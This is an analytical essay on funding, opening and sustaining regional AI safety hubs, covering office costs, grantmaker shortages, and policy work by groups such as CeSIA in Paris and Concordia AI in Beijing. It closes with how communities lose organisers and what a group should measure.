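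LISA has relied on larger grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving recommended £1,268,000, or about $1.65 million, for its general costs, according to Longterm Wiki's *London Initiative for Safe AI*. Mox raised $550,000 in total that year. The grant description doesn't say what period the money covers. Over one year, it would come to $137,000 a month, slightly more than Mox's entire monthly spending, and over two years, half that. LISA also charges its residents, so its full budget must be larger than the grant.

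An office's cost per user depends more on how many people use it than on how cheap the city is. If wages and rents in Lisbon were half those in San Francisco, an office like Mox would cost $78,000 to $85,000 a month there, a saving of only 35–40%. With 65 daily users, that would be around $1,250 each, compared with $2,000 in San Francisco. If only 20 people came, it would be about $4,000 each.

A new group should therefore start much smaller. Twelve people can rent a few desks in a coworking space, and a student group needs even less. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, gives each of its university groups basic funding of about $1,000 a year. One month of Mox's spending would fund 130 such groups for a year. These groups wouldn't give anyone a place to work full-time, but they could show which cities have enough interested people for an office.

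### Why money is no longer the main limit

Funding for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of people who can hand it out. Public estimates for nine funders add up to about $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. The totals are rough and count some money twice, because some funders give through others.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff working on AI safety |
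|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 2 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The 2026 figure per member of staff is $14 million at Coefficient Giving and $125 million at the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving told applicants in spring 2026 that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and that if it hired one fewer person, the money would usually go unused for another year. It extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

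This was a recruitment appeal, and some readers were sceptical. One, who has made grants for another funder, named five well-known safety organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they weren't fully funded if money was plentiful. Coefficient Giving replied that some groups wanted a wider range of donors, some extra spending fell below its standard, and some requests were waiting for staff to review them. Only the last reason supports its claim of a staff shortage, but it is the most relevant to hubs. A new hub in Denver may not know anyone who could get its request onto the waiting list, where established organisations already have a place.

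For such a hub, the shortage of grantmakers still has the same effect as a shortage of money. Even Mox, in central San Francisco, had only a few months of cash left in early 2026. Typical grant sizes add to the problem. Coefficient Giving's public AI grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, while those on Manifund, an open platform where donors can back projects quickly, averaged about $26,000. An organiser who needs $150,000 for a salary and a small office falls between the two. The Long-Term Future Fund gives grants of $5,000 to $200,000, which would fit, but it was in transition in 2026 and warned of delays. BlueDot's new fast grants are another option for a first project.

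More money can't quickly produce organisers either. A good organiser needs to know the local universities and employers, understand AI safety well enough to judge a research plan, and be willing to spend their time on leases and catering. Someone like that could also get a job at a lab or a large funder. A grantmaker who wants more regional hubs will probably achieve more by paying one capable organiser for two years than by covering office rent in five cities that have nobody to run an office.

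### How to open a hub

An organiser can test demand before spending much:

1. Find out who is already there. BlueDot keeps a list of people who have said which city they live in and that they want to work on AI safety.
2. Hold regular meetings for a few months. If few people return, try to work out whether the city, the idea or the organising is at fault.
3. Run a short course with existing teaching material, such as the AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook.
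4. Choose a local leader and pay them, because volunteers rarely have time for contracts and grant applications.
5. Get commitments from people who would use a desk most days, and rent only as many desks as they need.
6. Set up a legal body in time to sign contracts and receive grants.

A hub can open before it registers as a charity. LISA's founders incorporated the company in June 2023, but it didn't become a registered charity until January 2025, according to its Charity Commission entry, *Safe AI London Ltd*. By then the office had been open for 16 months.

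These steps help, but an office still needs people, and some will come only once there is a proper workplace. The best way round this is to find tenants who arrive as a group. LISA had MATS's London extension and ARENA, and Mox filled desks with visiting fellowships. A hub in Montreal or Austin could ask an existing fellowship to send one cohort there for the summer, or ask employers whether their remote staff nearby would use an office. If interested people are scattered across a country, the organiser can begin online. AI Safety Bulgaria's volunteers started with national courses in 2024 and began building an in-person group in Sofia the following year.

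One organiser has proposed sending experienced founders, called "free agents", to cities where nobody has taken these steps. Each would spend three to six months in a city helping a local leader start a hub, then move on. The local leader would be in charge from the beginning and receive a competitive local salary. The founder would bring a budget and a written guide, and would keep advising the leader every week or two after leaving. The organiser hopes to start at least four hubs in the first year, each with a fellowship that at least ten people complete, and would consider the effort worthwhile even if only half the hubs survived. Suggested cities include Seoul, Jakarta and Kyiv.

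The organiser offers two precedents, hubs in Singapore and Lisbon that outsiders founded with local help. He founded the Lisbon hub himself, and it attracted considerable interest but hadn't yet run its first fellowship when he wrote the proposal. Neither example shows that a hub can survive once its founder leaves. The local leader may leave as well, since anyone good enough to run the hub is likely to get offers from London or San Francisco. Some departures would count as successes under the plan, because one of its targets is for at least five people from each city to enter further fellowships or AI safety jobs in any location.

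A critic of the proposal argued that starting a hub depends on local knowledge and contacts, which a visitor doesn't have, and that experienced organisers could give the same advice from home. Visa rules can also limit how long a visitor stays. Georgia lets many foreigners stay for a year without a visa, but the organiser found that most visitors to Egypt get only 15 days and most visitors to Rwanda get 30. A funder could test the idea by paying for visits of two or three weeks to some cities and three months to others, following both with remote advice, and checking a year later which hubs were still running.

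## Building communities in other countries and influencing local policy

An experienced founder who spends three months in Jakarta can help start a course there. Influencing Indonesian AI policy takes longer, and some of that work may never be open to a foreigner. Officials draft laws and run consultations in their own language. Many governments reserve sensitive jobs for citizens, and the United States reserves most federal jobs for them. Officials also tend to trust people whose university or previous employer they know. Someone who doesn't know how a ministry works may hear about a new technical standard only after the committee has finished writing it.

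These are good reasons to expect local people to have an advantage, but they don't show that local groups change policy. These groups mostly report briefings, meetings and citations. To show an effect, a group would have to point to a law, safety test or company decision that would have been different without its work.

### London

UK AISI is part of the British government, which set it up with £100 million. Its director writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that it has tested more than 30 advanced models and run exercises with national security agencies to prepare for new AI capabilities. A nonprofit in Berkeley couldn't have run those exercises, and one in London probably couldn't have either.

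Location seems to matter less for UK AISI's work with the labs. In 2025, it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse and found dozens of vulnerabilities. By its own account, it also helped developers fix such weaknesses. Both companies are headquartered in San Francisco, but they have agreements with the British government that commit them to working with UK AISI, so its official status probably mattered more than being in the same city.

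UK AISI's testing may also have affected a release decision. According to *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* (2026), a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, in spring 2026 UK AISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the most capable model it had tested for cyberattacks, and OpenAI then limited access to approved defenders. But Anthropic had already withheld a model with similar abilities, so OpenAI may instead have been following its competitor.

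In May 2024, the British government announced that UK AISI would also open an office in San Francisco to recruit Bay Area engineers, work closely with the labs there and strengthen ties with the United States. Even with government backing and Google DeepMind nearby, the institute saw some value in being in the Bay Area too. This supports having a main office near the officials and a smaller one near the labs.

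### Washington and the American East Coast

In 2022, an organiser argued that the effective altruism movement in the United States should centre on the East Coast instead of the Bay Area. The East Coast has more leading universities, the federal government is in Washington, and a flight from London takes about eight hours to New York but eleven to San Francisco. The organiser also thought the change would make the movement look less like a project of Silicon Valley billionaires. However, the organiser was mainly discussing new projects, and accepted that AI safety organisations already in the Bay Area might be best placed there.

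Some replies were strong. Boston, New York and Washington are too far apart for people to meet every week, so they are three communities rather than one hub. Students recruited at Harvard don't have to work near Harvard. New York costs more than the Bay Area, and closer ties with famous universities could make the movement look more elitist. As with MIRI's proposed move, anyone who left would lose the funders and employers who stayed.

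The policy argument still holds despite these objections, but it applies mainly to Washington. A flight there takes under an hour and a half from New York and nearly six hours from San Francisco, so a researcher in New York can brief an official and return the same day. This gives the East Coast a modest advantage, but it doesn't give an interpretability team a reason to move.

A lot of AI policy work happens in Washington. In 2024, researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gave hundreds of briefings to officials and industry leaders and testified before Congress, according to CSET's *Letter from the Executive Director*. GovAI, a research organisation that began in Oxford, hosted cohorts in both Washington and London for the first time in 2025. This activity shows that officials will listen and that people want to work near them, but not which decisions changed.

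### France

CeSIA, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, opened in Paris in spring 2024. It grew out of EffiSciences, a group started by students at France's four *écoles normales supérieures*, which are small, highly selective universities. CeSIA teaches accredited AI safety courses at two of the four, and describes these courses as the only ones in France. In the two years before CeSIA opened, its founders reached more than 1,000 students and steered more than 30 towards careers in AI safety. The same team created ML4Good, a ten-day technical bootcamp that organisers have repeated more than ten times in Europe and elsewhere, partly with money from the European Commission.

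CeSIA's policy work quickly gave it access to policymakers. It held round tables with the French data protection and cybersecurity agencies, advised the government on a national body for testing AI, and helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it contributed to an expert consultation, and the final report to the organisers cited its contribution 11 times.

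The summit was a disappointment. President Macron used it to promise that France and Europe would accelerate, and CeSIA later wrote that it had brought no significant progress on international coordination. The organisers' experts cited CeSIA's contribution eleven times, but it apparently had little influence on the outcome.

In September 2025, CeSIA launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. CeSIA had already published an op-ed on red lines with the support of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The campaign is an example of a regional group and a hub working together. The Berkeley centre brought scientific standing, and CeSIA brought contacts with European officials that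 it had spent a year building.

CeSIA then commissioned a poll from OpinionWay and published the results in May 2026. Only 8% of French respondents wanted to speed up AI development, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it. Asked what should come first, 62% chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21% chose performance and innovation. A group in London could have paid for the same poll, but it would have had more trouble getting French politicians to discuss it. So far the politicians have not followed the public. France backed an EU amendment, which has since become law, that delays rules for high-risk AI systems by almost two years.

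In 2024 CeSIA was asking for money towards a yearly budget of $338,000, about what Mox spends in two and a half months. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether such a small organisation should do advocacy, research and field-building at once. Florent Berthet, CeSIA's head of operations, agreed that it might have to narrow its work later, but said that at the time the activities supported one another. Its courses produced volunteers, of whom it had more than 15, and its research on testing AI safeguards gave public institutions a reason to meet it.

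Berthet's answer is more convincing for Paris than for London, where separate organisations already run courses, do research and talk to officials. CeSIA has also narrowed its work a little, because a new organisation was due to take over ML4Good. But it still struggled most to find people for policy work who both understood AI risk and had good contacts in government.

### China

Concordia AI in Beijing is the strongest case for working locally. Its founder, Brian Tse, began his AI career at Tsinghua University, was an affiliate of GovAI in Britain, and advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models. He started Concordia after returning to Beijing, where he had helped write one of China's first sets of AI ethics principles. In *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse says that Concordia takes part in the national committees that set AI standards,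 advises government bodies, and helps companies develop safety policies.

Foreigners probably know Concordia best for its annual reports on the state of AI safety in China, which began in 2023. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models and named 11 key research groups. The 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April alone and named 28 groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). April may have been an unusual month, but the increase is large.

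Concordia's work with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading research institute, comes closer to showing an effect. In July 2025, they published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. The laboratory then used it to assess more than 20 models, and Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests, according to the acknowledgements in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In November 2026, Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI adapted the framework for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't recall such a model or monitor its use, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends more cautious limits before release. Evidence that a Chinese company had delayed or changed a model because it crossed one of those limits would settle whether the work has had an effect.

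Concordia also explains China and the West to each other. In October 2026, its staff briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and held meetings in New York and Washington. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that American researchers wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. At a conference in Berkeley, the podcast's host found that many people, including staff at frontier labs, assumed China never would. If they are wrong, they are unlikely to find out by talking to one another.

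An organisation in London or the Bay Area couldn't do most of this. It would have no place on a Chinese standards committee and few long-standing relationships with Chinese laboratories. Concordia seems to think that presence matters, since its job advertisement *Researcher, AI x Biosecurity* required the researcher to spend at least 70% of the year in Beijing. Chinese law also requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for temporary projects has to pass through the partner's bank account. An earlier attempt to import the field went badly, according to *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, which describes online forums full of expatriates repeating Western ideas in English and a founder who paid for technical research himself because he couldn't navigate Western funding.

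Concordia's position also limits its independence. It advises the government, helps companies with their safety policies and then rates their models. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, summarised by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino argues that Chinese philanthropy offers independent safety researchers "basically no money". That pushes people towards universities, companies and state institutions. Since 2023, China's Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. Concordia calls itself an independent social enterprise, so that clause may not bind it directly, but a Beijing organisation that publicly attacked government policy would take a serious risk.

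Some evidence suggests that Concordia can criticise companies. It publishes safety scores for 47 models in Chinese and English, and most Chinese models score well below OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* remarks that it does so "without apparent difficulty". Foreign readers therefore have more reason to trust Concordia's model tests than to take its silence about the government as a sign that it has no criticisms.

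### A network for Europe, and two examples from further away

The Zürich organiser who found London hard to reach has proposed a different structure for continental Europe in *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*. Volunteers would run local groups that meet regularly. National organisations would connect researchers with companies and ministries, and teach in the national language. An international network would share money and materials, and start groups in countries that have none.

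The examples of CeSIA and Concordia support the proposal's emphasis on national organisations, since governments make most of the decisions these groups want to influence. They don't support its preferred route of starting with one city and expanding, since CeSIA's founders worked across France from the beginning. The international layer is the least urgent, because the European Network for AI Safety already exists and, according to the proposal, is small partly because national organisations are weak. A funder who likes the plan should therefore first pay for policy staff in two or three capitals.

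ML4Good ran a bootcamp in Brazil in July 2024 with a local partner, the Condor Initiative. According to CeSIA, it led to four new or revived groups, including ones in Argentina and Colombia. That is a lot for ten days of teaching, but new groups often fade, so it would be more useful to know how many still meet and what their members now do.

FAR.AI, an established research nonprofit in Berkeley, chose Singapore for its first foreign office. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* includes a statement from the regulator IMDA, which is working with FAR.AI to test how persuasive chatbots are and what that means for vulnerable users. Doing research with a regulator is an unusually direct way to influence policy, and FAR.AI didn't need a large local community to do it. The approach suits a small, English-speaking state that welcomes foreign nonprofits, but it would be much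 harder in China.

### How regional communities fail

Regional communities can lose their organisers to the hubs when those organisers do well. *Changes in Community Dynamics*, a former organiser's account of the rationalist and effective altruist groups, says that large organisations in the Bay Area and Oxford hired successful organisers from elsewhere. The Centre for Effective Altruism advertised its grants for organisers as preparation for other jobs. The author feared that if too many groups lost their leaders at once, the supply of newcomers to the hubs would collapse as well.

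Whether that happens depends on where replacements come from. Suppose that a region has 12 groups with one organiser each, and that hubs hire a third of the organisers every year. If two new organisers a year arrive from outside, the number of groups falls towards six and levels off, because hubs are then hiring only as many organisers as arrive. But if the only new organisers are those the groups produce themselves, at an average of one per group every six years, the number of groups shrinks by a sixth each year, dropping below six in the fourth year and continuing to fall. The obvious protection is a grant that pays for a deputy as well as a leader.

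Losing organisers makes the other shortages worse. A newcomer in Bogotá may finish a good course and then find nobody nearby who can supervise a research project. Even with a remote mentor, they may have no local employer afterwards. CeSIA had eight employees when it described its first months, so even a successful national organisation could hire only a few of the 30 people its founders had steered into the field. The rest needed jobs at French universities, companies or public bodies, or had to leave.

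Some people don't see departures as a problem. They think a group has succeeded if a researcher it trained in São Paulo does better work at a lab in London than she could have done at home. One commenter on the former organiser's account had stayed in Philadelphia to guard against this kind of brain drain, but came to doubt that staying helped. He thought that ambitious people there were doing little for the members who weren't ambitious, and that he was getting little from those members in return.

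People who leave can also come back more useful. Alexandre Variengien, a co-founder of CeSIA, had worked at Redwood Research in Berkeley and co-written a well-known interpretability paper. Tse had worked with GovAI and OpenAI before he founded Concordia. Both organisations gained from the hubs because a founder returned. A funder could encourage such returns by offering two-year salaries to experienced people who want to go home.

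The reply is weaker for policy, because an official in Brasília can't easily consult a Brazilian who now works on model training in San Francisco, and a new organiser has to rebuild the same relationships. A community therefore needs to decide on its goals before it measures its results.

| Aim | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sending people to hubs | How many members work in AI safety two years later, compared with similar applicants the group turned away | Course completions |
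| Building research at home | Local paid jobs, and local people able to supervise others | Size of the mailing list |
| Influencing policy | Changes to a law, test or standard that officials themselves trace to the group | Meetings, citations and video views |

The comparison in the first row is rare. An audit of 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published results for rejected applicants or any other comparison group. A small community could make this comparison cheaply by asking all applicants for permission to contact them again in two years. To assess its influence on policy, it could have someone outside the group ask a few officials each year what they would have done differently without the group's advice.
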